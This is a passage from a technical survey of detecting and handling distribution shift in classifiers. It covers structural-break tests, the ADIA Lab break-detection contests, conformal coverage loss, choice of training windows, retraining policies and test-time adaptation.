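For MMD, the analyst can shuffle blocks of neighbouring inputs instead of single inputs, which preserves most of the dependence between them. The blocks need to be longer than the input window. A year of 20-day windows contains only about 12 that don't overlap, however many overlapping windows the analyst tests.

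Another correction is to fit an autoregressive model, which predicts each reading from the previous ones, and apply CUSUM to its errors. The model should be fitted only to data from before the period under test, because a break in the mean also makes neighbouring readings resemble each other. Fitting across the break can therefore overstate the dependence between readings and hide the break. In markets, daily returns are almost uncorrelated, but their sizes are correlated because turbulent days cluster. A test for a change in volatility therefore needs a correction even when a test for a change in the mean barely does.

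### The ADIA Lab challenges

ADIA Lab, a research institute in Abu Dhabi, ran a public contest in break detection with a $100,000 prize pool (ADIA Lab, 2025). Entrants received synthetic series of about 1,000 to 5,000 values, each with a marked point, and scored how likely it was that the generating process had changed there. The final ranking used AUC. The training set had 10,000 labelled series, and each of the two test sets had 10,000 more (CrunchDAO, *ADIA Lab Structural Break Challenge*). The breaks affected the mean, the variance, the shape of the distribution, its tails or the dependence between values.

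CrunchDAO's *ADIA Lab Structural Break Open Benchmark Challenge* gives AUCs of 0.8985 for second place and 0.8672 for tenth, so the winner scored at least 0.8985. AUC does not determine a false-alarm rate, but if the scores of series with and without breaks were normally distributed with equal spread, an AUC of 0.8985 would mean detecting roughly 56% of breaks at a false-alarm rate of 5%, and 30% at 1%.

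*ADIA Lab Structural Break Challenge Solution*, by aParsecFromFuture, describes the second-place method, which computed 2,408 features from each series. The features included summary statistics, tests comparing the two sides of the marked point, and the output of TabPFN, a network pre-trained for tabular data. The entrant selected the most useful features and trained LightGBM on them. LightGBM uses gradient boosting, which builds decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones.

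*Structural Break Detection* describes the seventh-place entry, which scored 0.8834 with a similar design. It used gradient boosting, and many of its features were ratios of a statistic after the marked point to the same statistic before it. One feature, which measures the dispersion of the whole series without comparing the two sides, initially accounted for up to 42% of the total importance. Adding other features reduced its share to about 24%. Its importance suggests that the classifier partly learned how the organisers' synthetic series with breaks differ from those without, a difference that may not exist in real data.

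Entrants reported poor results from neural networks applied directly to the series. Hong and Gu first compared the two segments with a network designed to compare sentences. Its AUC was close to chance, whereas their final pipeline reached 0.8862 on the public test set.

Another entrant's collection of 25 methods, also called *Structural Break Detection*, reports similar failures for a transformer and an LSTM. The entrant scored each method on two local datasets. The best method on the first dataset had an AUC of 0.793 there but only 0.653 on the second, while a more strongly regularised method scored 0.742 and 0.771. The entrant recommends the more regularised method, but chose it using the results from both datasets, so neither gives an unbiased estimate of its performance.

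The 2025 task was easier than live monitoring because entrants knew which point to test for a break and had all the data after it. CrunchDAO's *ADIA Lab x Crunch* (2026) describes a real-time edition that removes both advantages. After a history without breaks, between 10 and 1,000 new values arrive one at a time, and half of the series break at an unknown point among them. The entrant must score every step before seeing the next value.

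A break is hard to detect soon after it happens because few values are available. If the mean moves by half a standard deviation, the average of 500 independent values after the break differs from the old mean by about 11 standard errors, but the average of the first 10 differs by only about 1.6. The detector must also consider many possible starting points, so random variation is more likely to look like a break at one of them.

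The scoring also changed. At each step, CrunchDAO computes an AUC that compares series that have already broken with those that haven't. The final score is the average of these AUCs, weighted by the number of broken series times the number of unbroken ones at each step. Because series are compared only within the same step, a detector gains nothing by raising its score over time. The final deadline was 1 October 2026, with the winners due at ADIA Lab's symposium on 26–28 October.

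Half of these series contain a break, a far higher share than an operator should expect among typical stretches of a few hundred readings. A detector tuned on them would therefore need recalibration before use.

### One shift, eight different outcomes

Even a perfect break detector would not show how much a change harms a particular classifier. Chorok Lee (2026), in *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, compared eight classification tasks across the same pandemic. The data are tables of supply-chain orders rather than time series, and the tasks include predicting an order's payment terms or shipping condition.

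Lee's models return a set of possible classes instead of one. Coverage is the share of orders whose set contains the correct class, and the target was 90%. To reach it, conformal prediction takes each recent labelled order and adds up the model's probabilities from the most likely class down to the correct one. It then finds the limit that 90% of these totals do not exceed. If the limit is 0.96 and a new order has class probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the running totals are 0.6, 0.9 and 1.0, so the set contains the first two classes.

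Lee trained LightGBM models on orders from before February 2020, calibrated the sets on part of the data from February to July, and tested them on later orders. The results are averages over 50 training runs, except for the accuracy changes:

| Task | Coverage, Feb–Jul 2020 | Coverage, later | Loss (points) | Share of top feature | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment terms | 90.8% | 13.7% | 77.1 | 54.2% | +4.0 |
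| Shipping condition | 93.5% | 21.8% | 71.6 | 50.7% | +11.9 |
| Sales group | 83.6% | 12.4% | 71.2 | 47.3% | +1.0 |
| Shipping point | 91.2% | 72.7% | 18.5 | 48.8% | +13.1 |
| Delivery terms, item | 95.0% | 83.7% | 11.3 | 28.9% | +63.4 |
| Plant | 92.0% | 81.4% | 10.6 | 23.9% | −8.7 |
| Delivery terms, order | 95.5% | 87.0% | 8.5 | 23.7% | +7.6 |
| Sales office | 99.9% | 99.9% | 0.1 | 42.6% | −0.2 |

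MMD, a classifier test and the population stability index (a measure common in credit scoring) each detected a shift in all eight tasks, but their results had a rank correlation of at most 0.19 with the loss of coverage. They agreed partly because Lee counted a stability index above 0.002 as a shift, while the conventional threshold is 0.1.

The low correlation is also unsurprising. Lee lists one set of inputs for the five order-level tasks and another for the three item-level tasks. A test that uses only these inputs gives the same result whether the model predicts the sales office, which lost almost no coverage, or the payment terms, which lost 77 points.

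Reliance on a single feature tracked the losses much better, with a rank correlation of 0.83. A model that depends mainly on one input has little other information to use when that input changes. Lee measured this reliance with SHAP values, which divide each prediction among the model's inputs. The "share of top feature" is the most important input's average absolute SHAP value divided by the sum of those averages for all inputs.

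With only eight tasks, the 95% interval for this correlation runs from 0.30 to 1.00. Lee also tried four other measures of concentration, and none was significantly correlated with the loss. The number of classes also correlated with the loss (0.74), and eight tasks are too few to separate its effect from that of concentration.

Two of the three worst tasks relied mainly on the sales document number, an identifier that is new for almost every order. A modeller would normally exclude such an input. But the identifier alone can't explain the collapse, because document numbers were also new in 2019, and when Lee trained on 2018 and tested on the second half of 2019, no task lost more than 2.0 points of coverage.

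Adding eight datasets from other fields gave a correlation of 0.85 across 16 tasks. But four of the eight had no real shift, so their stable coverage is weak support. Among the other four, a forest-cover model with a top share of 49.8% lost 81.8 points of coverage. Models for drifting gas sensors and for body sensors on new people had low top shares and kept their coverage. A network-attack model with a top share of 21.1% lost 15.9 points on average, with large variation between runs.

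The measure works best for LightGBM. The correlation was 0.67 and 0.55 for two other kinds of gradient boosting, 0.43 for a neural network and 0.30 for random forests. The size of the performance drop also depended on the model. In the shipping-condition task, LightGBM lost 71.6 points and CatBoost, another gradient-boosting method, lost 1.1. In the shipping-point task, LightGBM lost 18.5 points and CatBoost lost 61.8.

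In all three severe cases, the accuracy column shows that the most likely class was correct slightly more often than before. The models had also become more confident, which Lee interprets as confident misclassification. But Lee's rule can also exclude correct answers. If a model gives the correct class a probability of 0.99 and the limit is 0.96, the rule leaves that class out and the set is empty. Unless Lee's software always keeps the most likely class, part of the lost coverage may come from correct predictions whose probability exceeded the limit. The shift would still seriously harm a user who needed reliable sets, but it might not harm one who used only the top prediction.

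Retraining every quarter helped some tasks more than others. In a single run, it raised coverage by 18.9 points for the shipping condition ($p = 0.036$, or 0.11 after correction for testing three tasks). Coverage for payment terms rose by 15.5 points, which was not significant, and coverage for the sales group rose only from 0.0% to 2.2%.

### Alarms only when risk increases

An operator can avoid alarms over harmless shifts by directly testing whether the loss that matters has risen too far. Podkopaev and Ramdas developed a method for this in *Tracking the Risk of a Deployed Model and Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2022). The operator chooses a loss, such as the error rate or the share of prediction sets that miss the correct class, and a tolerance for how much it may rise. The method computes an upper confidence limit on the old loss from held-out data from the old period, and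 a lower confidence limit on the new loss from newly labelled data. It raises an alarm when the lower limit on the new loss exceeds the upper limit on the old loss by more than the tolerance.

The lower limit must stay valid however often the operator checks it. With an ordinary 5% test, each check adds another chance of a false alarm, and someone who checks after every label will eventually get a false alarm even if nothing changes.

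A sequential test avoids this, and it can work like a bet. Suppose the old error rate is at most 10% and the operator tolerates a rise of 5 percentage points, to 15%. The operator starts with an imaginary stake of 1, doubles it after each error and multiplies it by $0.70/0.85 \approx 0.82$ after each correct answer. At an error rate of exactly 15%, the expected multiplier is $0.15 \times 2 + 0.85 \times 0.82 \approx 1$, so the stake doesn't grow on average. The probability that it ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20, so an alarm set at 20 has a false-alarm probability of at most 5% over the entire deployment.

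If the error rate rises to 30%, the stake grows by about 7% per label and reaches 20 after roughly 42 labels. If it rises only to 12%, the stake tends to shrink, however much the inputs have changed.

Suppose the limit is 50% for the index classifier whose error rate rises from 48.4% to 51.6%. Even the best fixed bet would take about 5,850 trading days, or 23 years, to grow to 20 times its starting stake, so the signal is too weak for a fast and reliable alarm.

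The method needs labels, but only for a random sample of cases. A bank that learns outcomes only for the loans it approved doesn't have a random sample of applicants, so the result would apply only to approved loans.

Dependence between errors also affects the bet, because the 5% guarantee requires that the chance of an error, given everything that has happened so far, never exceeds the 15% limit. A classifier that is wrong on 10% of calm days and 40% of turbulent ones has an average error rate of 13% if a tenth of days are turbulent. That is below the limit, but a long turbulent spell would probably still trigger an alarm. Although this would be a false alarm about the long-run average, it would correctly warn that the current error rate is above the limit.

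## Choosing which past data to train and validate on

An alarm shows that the data have changed, but the analyst still has to decide which past examples to use when refitting the classifier. The choice amounts to giving each example a weight. Training then looks for the classifier $f$ that minimises

$$\sum_{\tau \le t} w_\tau\, L\big(f(X_\tau), Y_\tau\big),$$

where $t$ is today, $L$ is the loss on one example and $w_\tau$ is the weight of the example from day $\tau$.

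### Five sets of weights

A rolling window gives the most recent examples a weight of 1 and all others 0, while an expanding window gives every example a weight of 1. Fading weights avoid the rolling window's sudden cut-off by giving an example from day $\tau$ the weight $w_\tau = \lambda^{t-\tau}$, where $t$ is today and $\lambda$ is slightly below 1. Similarity weights depend on how closely conditions on day $\tau$ resemble today's, regardless of the date. An analyst can also remove an anomalous period by setting its weights to 0.

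Take an invented market with six years of data, including a crisis in year 2. Volatility today is 35%. The fading weights fall by 30% for each year of age, which corresponds to a daily $\lambda$ of 0.9986. The likeness weights are $\exp\left(-(v_\tau - 35)^2/200\right)$, where $v_\tau$ is the year's volatility in per cent. The table gives each year's share of the total weight in per cent:

| Year | Volatility | Rolling (3 years) | Expanding | Fading | Likeness | Crisis removed |
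|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 0 | 17 | 6 | 7 | 20 |
| 2 | 40% | 0 | 17 | 8 | 47 | 0 |
| 3 | 20% | 0 | 17 | 12 | 17 | 20 |
| 4 | 12% | 33 | 17 | 17 | 4 | 20 |
| 5 | 15% | 33 | 17 | 24 | 7 | 20 |
| 6 | 20% | 33 | 17 | 34 | 17 | 20 |

Weighting examples unequally uses the data less efficiently. If all days are equally noisy, an average with weights $w$ is as precise as a plain average over $(\sum w)^2/\sum w^2$ examples. By this measure, the fading weights leave the equivalent of 4.5 years of data, and the likeness weights 3.4 years.

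The likeness weights put almost half of the total weight on a single crisis. This helps if the relation between returns and labels depends on volatility, because year 2 then shows how the market behaves in conditions like today's, but it does harm if the two crises have only their volatility in common. Weighting by likeness suits covariate shift because it makes the training inputs resemble current ones, but it cannot reveal that the same input should now get a different label.

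### The case for removing a crash or pandemic

Economists argued about whether to remove extreme months from their data in 2020, when American payroll employment fell by about 15% in one month. Their standard tool is the vector autoregression (VAR), which forecasts several series at once from the past values of all of them. A few extreme months can dominate a VAR's fit just as crash days can dominate a classifier's, although a VAR predicts quantities rather than classes.

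In a July 2020 blog post, the economist Francis Diebold wrote that the pandemic recession was in some respects a "massive burst of noise" that could severely distort parameter estimates. In the first version of their paper (2020), Schorfheide and Song found that a vector autoregression estimated on American data up to the end of 2019 gave more stable and reasonable forecasts than one re-estimated as new observations arrived.

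*Real-Time Forecasting with a (Standard) Mixed-Frequency VAR During a Pandemic* (2024) compares the model's forecasts with those of professionals. The model was unchanged except that the crisis observations were excluded from estimation. It did badly in the second quarter of 2020 and then matched the median professional forecast. This suggests that an old relationship can remain useful after a shock, although the comparison covers only one pandemic.

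An analyst who removes crash data from the training set also needs to decide when to stop. If the crash turns out to be a lasting break, the discarded data are the only examples of the new state.

### The case for keeping it

Lenza and Primiceri (2020), in *How to estimate a VAR after March 2020*, accepted that dropping the pandemic months might be acceptable for estimating parameters, but considered it inappropriate for forecasting because it vastly understates uncertainty about the future. In the published version (2022), they wrote only that dropping them "may underestimate uncertainty". Their alternative keeps the observations but reduces their influence by letting the model's noise be larger from March 2020 onwards.

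The same idea works on the 500-day example, in which 25 crash days had a standard deviation of 5% and the other days 1%. Weighting each day by the inverse of its variance gives a crash day 1/25 the weight of an ordinary day. The crash's share of the fit falls from 57% to 5%, and the fitted coefficient changes from −0.01 to 0.09, close to the correct 0.10 for ordinary days. In a regression, these weights follow from the noise in the outcome, but a classifier's labels are only "up" or "down", so using the weights there is a decision to discount turbulent days.

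Models with stochastic volatility, in which the size of the noise varies over time, automatically give less weight to extreme observations. *BVARs and Stochastic Volatility* (2023) notes that a model in which volatility changes slowly treats one extreme month as the start of a volatile period, and so also gives less weight to the ordinary months that follow. Adding a separate outlier term fixes this by treating the extreme month as a temporary spike.

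*Modeling Macroeconomic Variations After COVID-19* (2021) keeps the pandemic data but treats COVID as an extra shock and controls for it. Unadjusted, the data would dominate the estimates, but the extreme values may carry economic information, and too few were available at the time to model a changed distribution. After the COVID component was removed, the estimated responses to economic shocks resembled those from before the pandemic.

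A flexible model may be able to train on the data without any such adjustment. *Nowcasting in a Pandemic using Non-Parametric Mixed Frequency VARs* (2020) estimates economic growth with decision trees. A tree can put the pandemic months on their own branch, with average growth of perhaps −10%, and leave its other branches unchanged. The tree-based model did better than a linear VAR, particularly around the pandemic. To do the same, a classifier needs an input that separates crash days from the rest, such as volatility. The new branch is also fitted to very little data.

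The strongest reason to keep a crash in the data is that a classifier can't learn how to behave in a crash from any other data, as Poudel proved with the two-worlds argument. Few experiments have directly tested how dropping a crash affects a classifier. The NASDAQ experiment is the closest in subject, but it kept the crash in both training sets and dropped the calmer years before the pandemic instead.

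An analyst could reasonably give crash days little weight in training and still use them to test how the classifier performs in a crash. Deleting them from the test window is much harder to defend, because the score would then measure performance only in calm conditions.

### Recent or full history in medical data

Zhou, Chen and Lipton (2023), in *Evaluating Model Performance in Medical Datasets Over Time*, compared training on recent data with training on the full history for classifiers of patient records and chest X-rays. None of the inputs was a time series. At each date, they trained one model on the last four periods (months for COVID-19 data, years otherwise) and another on all the data up to then, and tested both on every later period. They also trained a third model on a random sample of the full history, the same size as the recent window, which helps to separate the benefit of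 more data from the effect of older data.

As the models aged, training on the full history was more reliable in every dataset but one. The exception was a national dataset of 941,140 hospital patients with COVID-19, where models trained on the latest four months predicted deaths better at every model age. The random sample of older data did about as well as the full history, so extra examples added little and recency mattered more.

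A regional COVID-19 dataset from Pennsylvania gave the opposite result. It had only 35,293 patients, and models trained on either of the smaller training sets did worse than models trained on the full history. The two datasets cover almost the same months of the same disease, so the speed of change alone is not enough to determine how much history to use. The regional models probably benefited more from extra patients than from more recent ones.

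Old data also helped when fields disappeared from the cancer records. American registries introduced a set of fields on the extent of disease in 1988 and removed it in 2003. Lung cancer survival models trained only on recent years lost much of their AUC after the removal, while models also trained on patients from before 1988 avoided the drop. Zhou and colleagues suggest that these models could use older fields instead. A rolling window would have discarded the pre-1988 patients, who were the only training examples without the newer fields.

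### Choosing the window by recent errors

An analyst can also use the data to choose the window. Capponi and colleagues, whose error bound links window length to model complexity, built Adaptive Tournament Model Selection (ATOMS) to select both together. ATOMS forecasts the size of returns, so it is a regression method, not a classifier.

In each month, ATOMS sets aside a random 20% of trading days for validation and uses the rest for training. The candidates are random forests and three kinds of penalised linear model, with various settings. Each trains on the last 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 months, or on the full history.

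To compare models A and B, ATOMS computes $\hat\Delta_m$, the average squared error of A minus that of B over the validation days of the last $m$ months. A short look-back gives a noisy answer, and a long one may give an outdated answer. ATOMS estimates both costs and picks the $m$ with the smallest sum:

$$\hat\psi_m + \max_{i \le m}\left(\left|\hat\Delta_m - \hat\Delta_i\right| - \hat\psi_m - \hat\psi_i\right)_+ .$$

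Here $\hat\psi_m$ is an allowance for chance, which shrinks as validation days accumulate. The second term looks for any shorter look-back that disagrees with the longer one by more than chance would explain, and the plus sign means that negative values count as zero. An invented comparison shows how it works:

| Look-back | Error of A minus error of B | Allowance for chance | Cost of old data | Sum |
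|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 |
| 12 months | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 |
| 60 months | −0.20 | 0.07 | 0.28 | 0.35 |

A had the smaller error over 60 months, but the 60-month and 12-month results differ by too much to be chance. ATOMS therefore uses the 12-month look-back and selects B.

When there are many candidate models, ATOMS runs a tournament. It draws one model at random, compares every other remaining model with it and keeps only those that beat it. It repeats this until a drawn model beats all the others that remain. The expected number of comparisons grows only linearly with the number of candidates.

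Comparing models in pairs reduces noise, because a turbulent month raises the errors of both models and much of that increase cancels in the difference. Each pair also gets its own look-back window, since rankings can change at different times. For example, two linear models may have kept the same ranking for ten years, while a forest overtook both last spring.

Capponi and colleagues tested ATOMS on 17 American industry portfolios from January 1990 to November 2016, with 129 predictors. They compared it with selection over fixed validation windows, with cross-validation over the last 36 months and with a two-regime model. The table gives $R^2$ averaged over industries, where zero means no better than always predicting a return of zero:

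| Method | 1990–2016 | June–Oct 1990 | May–Oct 2001 | Nov 2007–June 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATOMS | 0.049 | 0.027 | 0.125 | 0.041 |
| Last 32 months | 0.022 | 0.009 | 0.096 | −0.001 |
| Last 128 months | 0.041 | −0.031 | 0.123 | 0.035 |
| Full history | 0.043 | −0.031 | 0.117 | 0.039 |
| Cross-validation | 0.035 | −0.009 | 0.071 | 0.014 |
| Two regimes | −0.026 | −0.441 | 0.081 | −0.008 |

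Over the full period, ATOMS was 14% ahead of the best fixed window. Among the fixed windows, the shortest did best in the 1990 recession, the middle one in 2001 and the longest in 2008. Capponi and colleagues offer two reasons why a short window is not always best in a crisis. Crisis data are volatile, so a longer look-back steadies the comparison, and older data may include a previous crisis that resembles the current one more than last year's data do. The second reason also supports weighting past data by their similarity to current data.

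They attribute the 1990 result to the oil shock that followed Iraq's invasion of Kuwait, which had no precedent in their data, but the dates suggest another explanation. The data begin in September 1987, so in 1990 the 128-month window was the same as the full history, and the 32-month window left out at most five months of it. From July 1990 on, the omitted months included October 1987, when the stock market crashed. The gap between 0.009 and −0.031 may therefore come more from removing one crash from validation than from favoring recent data in general. In any case, the gap is based on five months of returns.

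The advantage of ATOMS almost disappears when only the direction of the forecast counts, which is the closest this study comes to classification. One test portfolio bought every industry with a positive forecast and bet against every industry with a negative one, in equal amounts. Its average monthly Sharpe ratio was 0.359 with ATOMS and between 0.351 and 0.354 with the three fixed windows. In the 2008 crisis, the 128-month window did slightly better than ATOMS. A classifier of market direction might therefore gain very little from ATOMS. The gain was clearer in a second portfolio that also used the size of the forecasts, where the ratio was 0.333 with ATOMS and 0.303 with the full history.

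An earlier study recorded which training windows a similar method chose during the pandemic crash. Yang and Lucas (2022), in *DMS, AE, DAA*, forecast index returns with small linear models trained on the last 22, 44, 63, 126 or 252 days. At each date $t$, they chose the model with the smallest weighted sum of past errors,

$$\sum_{\tau=t-99}^{t} \lambda^{t-\tau}\, |\hat y_\tau - y_\tau|^p .$$

With $\lambda = 0.8$, an error from ten days ago has 11% of the weight of today's error, and with $\lambda = 0.99$ it has 90%. A smaller $\lambda$ therefore gives relatively more weight to recent errors, although the paper mistakenly states the opposite.

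For two-day returns on the NASDAQ-100, the method selected the 22-day window throughout the most volatile stretch of 2020 and windows of 126 or 252 days once the market had settled. Yang and Lucas picked the settings for this analysis afterwards. Each of their models also had at most a few coefficients, so 22 days of data is more workable for them than it would be for a neural network.

### When the scoring rule decides the answer

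The choice of success measure can matter as much as the choice of training window. QuantPedia's *Does More History Help?* (October 2026), a practitioner study, fitted four hidden Markov models to weekly measures of market stress. Their training data began in 1970, 1980, 1990 or 2000 and ended in 2009, and the models were tested on data from 2010 to 2023.

Models trained on shorter histories assigned a higher likelihood (probability) to the test data, but they failed to capture crisis regimes. The model trained on data from 1970 onward did better on regime stability, economic interpretation and trading strategy results.

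A mostly calm test window can produce this kind of disagreement. Suppose a model without a good crisis regime scores 0.05 higher in log-likelihood than a model with one in each of 700 calm weeks, and 1 lower in each of 30 crisis weeks. Its total is 5 higher (35 − 30), although it does worse in the weeks when a user most needs the regime. A classifier's average loss over a calm validation window has the same weakness.

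QuantPedia concludes that the longest history generalises better, but this depends on preferring the other measures, and interpretability is partly a matter of judgement. An analyst who chooses a measure after seeing the candidates' scores is selecting on the test window. Deciding beforehand how much a crisis week should count would avoid this.

### Where to put the validation window

Analysts usually validate on the latest data before deployment, because those data most resemble the future. The drawback is that the model never trains on them. Cai and Ye (2025), in *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift*, measured how much this hurts performance on a tabular benchmark with classification and regression tasks.

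In the index example, the usual arrangement trains on 2005–2016, validates on 2017–2018 and tests from 2019. Cai and Ye's alternative is to validate on the oldest data, say 2005–2006, and train on 2007–2018, so that the training data runs right up to the test window. The validation window then comes just before the training data and is about as far from it as the test window is, so it should show a similar amount of shift.

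Cai and Ye's split raised test performance by 2.18% relative to the usual arrangement, averaged over 11 kinds of model. Randomly assigning the data before the test window to training and validation gave nearly the same gain, 2.17%, but was far less stable. The random split increased the standard deviation of the scores by 154% on average, compared with 17% for Cai and Ye's split.

Further experiments with three of the models separated two causes. Moving the training data closer to the test window, with the validation set unchanged, improved performance by 1.62%. Making the distance from training to validation more like the distance from training to test improved it by 0.59%. Validating on older instead of newer data reduced performance by 0.91%, less than the gain from more recent training data.

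The random split does not leak test data here, because the test window still comes last. But it would be risky for a time-series classifier, because overlap between training and validation windows would favour the model that memorises best. Validating on an older block, with a gap before the training data, avoids this problem.

It also assumes that the world changes by similar amounts over similar intervals. Cai and Ye found regular trends and weekly or yearly cycles in their datasets, which fit this assumption. The assumption fails if, for example, a market crashes on only one side of the training period. In that case, an analyst can choose the settings on the latest data and then refit the chosen model on all the data, including the validation window. No validation data is then left to check the refitted model, which is a problem for networks that use the validation loss to decide when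 to stop training.

### When to retrain

Retraining on a schedule is simple, but each new model needs testing and approval. In *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, Rahman and Tabassum (2026) asked whether a lender could retrain only when the data justify it. They used 1,347,681 loans issued between June 2007 and December 2018, 20% of which ended in default. They trained XGBoost, a gradient boosting method, on ten inputs such as income and credit score. The data are tabular records with dates, not time series.

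They simulated yearly decisions from 2010 to 2018 under four policies. One never updated the model. Another recalibrated it every year, which adjusts its probabilities but keeps its ranking of borrowers. A third retrained every year on the previous three years. The fourth acted on a drift signal, the average difference between this year's inputs and those of recent years:

- If the signal was low, it did nothing.
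- If the signal was moderate, it recalibrated, but only if the calibration error was above a limit. This error is the typical gap between predicted and actual default rates.
- If the signal was high, it retrained, and it also recalibrated if the calibration error was too high or the AUC too low.

Rahman and Tabassum charged five units for each retraining and one for each recalibration. Their measure of instability is the average yearly change in AUC plus that in calibration error:

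| Policy | Mean AUC | Mean calibration error | Instability | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No updates | 0.608 | 0.035 | 0.032 | 0 |
| Yearly recalibration | 0.608 | 0.026 | 0.042 | 9 |
| Yearly retraining | 0.661 | 0.025 | 0.031 | 45 |
| Drift-triggered | 0.641 | 0.032 | 0.029 | 12 |

The triggered policy retrained once and recalibrated twice in nine years, and it kept about 62% of the AUC gain that yearly retraining achieved over the model that never changed. Rahman and Tabassum report that it cost 12 units, 73% less than yearly retraining. At their own prices, however, one retraining and two recalibrations cost 7 units, which would be 84% less. They do not explain the difference, but a five-unit charge for training the first model would account for it.

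That single retraining may have helped partly because the original model was trained only on loans issued between mid-2007 and the end of 2009, a period dominated by the financial crisis. Replacing that model once could easily matter more than any later update.

The policy was also selected with hindsight. Rahman and Tabassum tried 69 pairs of drift thresholds on the years 2010 to 2018, which produced 23 different policies, and reported one that had low instability and moderate cost on those same years. A lender in 2010 could not have selected it this way because the later data did not exist yet. The difference in instability between triggered and yearly retraining is also well within the uncertainty of nine yearly observations.

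The simulation also assumes that labels arrive quickly. The model for 2015 trains on loans issued up to the end of 2014, but a lender would not yet know which of the newest loans would default. Yearly retraining relies most on fresh labels, so a realistic label delay might narrow its lead in AUC.

The rule would not respond to pure concept drift, even if the AUC had fallen sharply, because its first step checks only the inputs. A lender could fix this by letting a fall in AUC trigger retraining by itself, once enough loans have known outcomes.

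A trigger also cannot guarantee that the new model will be better. Quarterly retraining barely helped on one of the three supply-chain tasks that Chorok Lee tested. Before switching, a lender can run both models on the same incoming loans and compare their errors once the outcomes are known, much as ATOMS compares a pair of candidates. The lender can then keep using the old model until the evidence favours the new one.

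## Changing the model to cope with shift

A few weeks into a shift, there may be too few new labels to retrain a classifier. An analyst can instead build the classifier so that shifts affect it less, or adjust it using new inputs alone. Each method works only if something stays the same:

| Method | What must stay the same | New labels needed |
|---|---|---|
| Normalising each input window | The link between a window's shape and its label | None |
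| Test-time adaptation | The way inputs group into classes | None |
| Invariant features | Relations that held in every training period | None |
| Ensembles | The accuracy of at least some members | Only to reweight them |
| Regime-switching models | How the series behaves within each regime | None |
| Meta-learning | Whatever the new task shares with earlier ones | A few |
| Pretrained models | Patterns common to many kinds of series | None, or some for fine-tuning |

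### Normalising each input window

Changes in level and scale are the easiest to remove. The analyst rescales each input window by its own mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$, instead of by figures from the training window:

$$x'_i = \frac{x_i - m}{s}.$$

If volatility doubles, every return in the window and $s$ both double, so the classifier receives the same input as before. The calculation uses only the input window, so it cannot leak later data. Reversible instance normalisation (RevIN), a common version for forecasting, restores the original level and scale to the forecast. A classifier doesn't need that step because its output is a class.

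The method fails when the label depends on level or scale. In the factory example, a bearing counts as worn when its vibration level exceeds 7, but after rescaling, every input window has a mean of zero. The index classifier would lose information about how volatile the last 20 days were and whether the market had risen over them. An analyst can supply $m$ and $s$ as extra inputs, but this brings the shift back into the model.

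### Adapting without labels

Many networks also normalise the values that pass between their layers. A batch-normalisation layer turns each internal value $u$ into

$$\gamma\,\frac{u-\mu}{\sigma} + \beta .$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of $u$ in the training data, and training also sets $\gamma$ and $\beta$. A deployed network normally keeps all four fixed.

The simplest form of test-time adaptation recalculates $\mu$ and $\sigma$ from a batch of recent inputs. Suppose a shift turns every $u$ into $au+b$, with $a$ above zero. The mean becomes $a\mu+b$ and the standard deviation $a\sigma$, so the refreshed layer computes

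$$\frac{(au+b)-(a\mu+b)}{a\sigma} = \frac{u-\mu}{\sigma},$$

which is what it computed before the shift.

Refreshing the normalisation mean $\mu$ from a recent batch works only if the batch contains the usual mix of classes. Suppose an internal value averages −1 when a person sits and 1 when they walk, and the two are equally common in training, so that $\mu$ is 0. If the person walks throughout a recent batch, the refreshed $\mu$ is 1. Walking then averages 0 after normalisation, halfway between the training averages for sitting and walking.

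Tent, a method that Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues published in 2021, goes further by adjusting $\gamma$ and $\beta$ to make the predictions more confident. It measures uncertainty by the entropy of the predicted class probabilities $p_k$,

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k ,$$

which is highest when all classes are equally likely and zero when the model is certain. The steps are:

1. Collect a batch of recent inputs without labels.
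2. Predict their classes and average the entropy of the predictions.
3. Change $\gamma$ and $\beta$ slightly in the direction that lowers this average.
4. Use the updated network for prediction, and repeat with the next batch.

Lowering the entropy of the predictions can improve accuracy if the classes form separate groups. When a shift moves the groups a little, the old boundary may cut through the edge of one of them, and inputs near the boundary get uncertain predictions. Reducing that uncertainty tends to move the boundary back into the gap between the groups.

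But the correct label appears nowhere in the calculation. With two classes, let $p$ be the probability of a rise and $z = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$ its log-odds. Then

$$\frac{dH}{dz} = -z\,p(1-p),$$

so lowering the entropy of one prediction raises $z$ if it is positive and lowers it if it is negative. A prediction that leans the wrong way leans further. (In a batch, all inputs share $\gamma$ and $\beta$, so an uncertain prediction can also be dragged across the boundary by confident ones.) The table shows how the logistic loss changes as a classifier becomes more confident of a rise:

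| Probability of a rise | Entropy | Loss if the index rises | Loss if it falls | Average loss if it rises 52% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.22 | 1.61 | 0.89 |
| 0.9 | 0.33 | 0.11 | 2.30 | 1.16 |

The entropy halves while the average loss rises by more than 60%. Accuracy stays at 52% throughout because the predicted class never changes.

A network can reach zero entropy by assigning every input to the same class with certainty. SHOT, another adaptation method, discourages this by adding a term that favours spreading predictions evenly across the classes. That term causes errors when the true classes are uneven, as they are for someone who sleeps all night.

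### A test on markets from 2020 to 2025

In *Test-Time Adaptation for Non-stationary Time Series*, Wu, Deng and colleagues (2026) tried both kinds of update on market-direction prediction. They used a small convolutional network that predicts the next day's direction for SPY, QQQ (a fund that tracks the NASDAQ-100) and the euro–dollar exchange rate from 96-day windows of returns, momentum and volatility measures. They trained it on data from 2000–2016, validated it on 2017–2019 and tested it on 2020–2025.

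One version of the network never changes, a second refreshes $\mu$ and $\sigma$, and a third updates $\gamma$ and $\beta$ by gradient steps on a loss that combines the entropy with two safeguards. A consistency term penalises predictions that change when the input window changes slightly, such as when its values grow by 5% or a few days are blanked out. A drift penalty discourages large changes in $\gamma$ and $\beta$ from one day to the next.

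Each day, the third version collects the latest 64 input windows. If the average entropy of the model's predictions on them is above the 80th percentile of the validation values, it only updates $\mu$ and $\sigma$. Otherwise it takes up to five gradient steps. The paper's account of the experiments may also describe the opposite rule, with gradient steps on high-entropy days, so it is unclear which rule produced the results.

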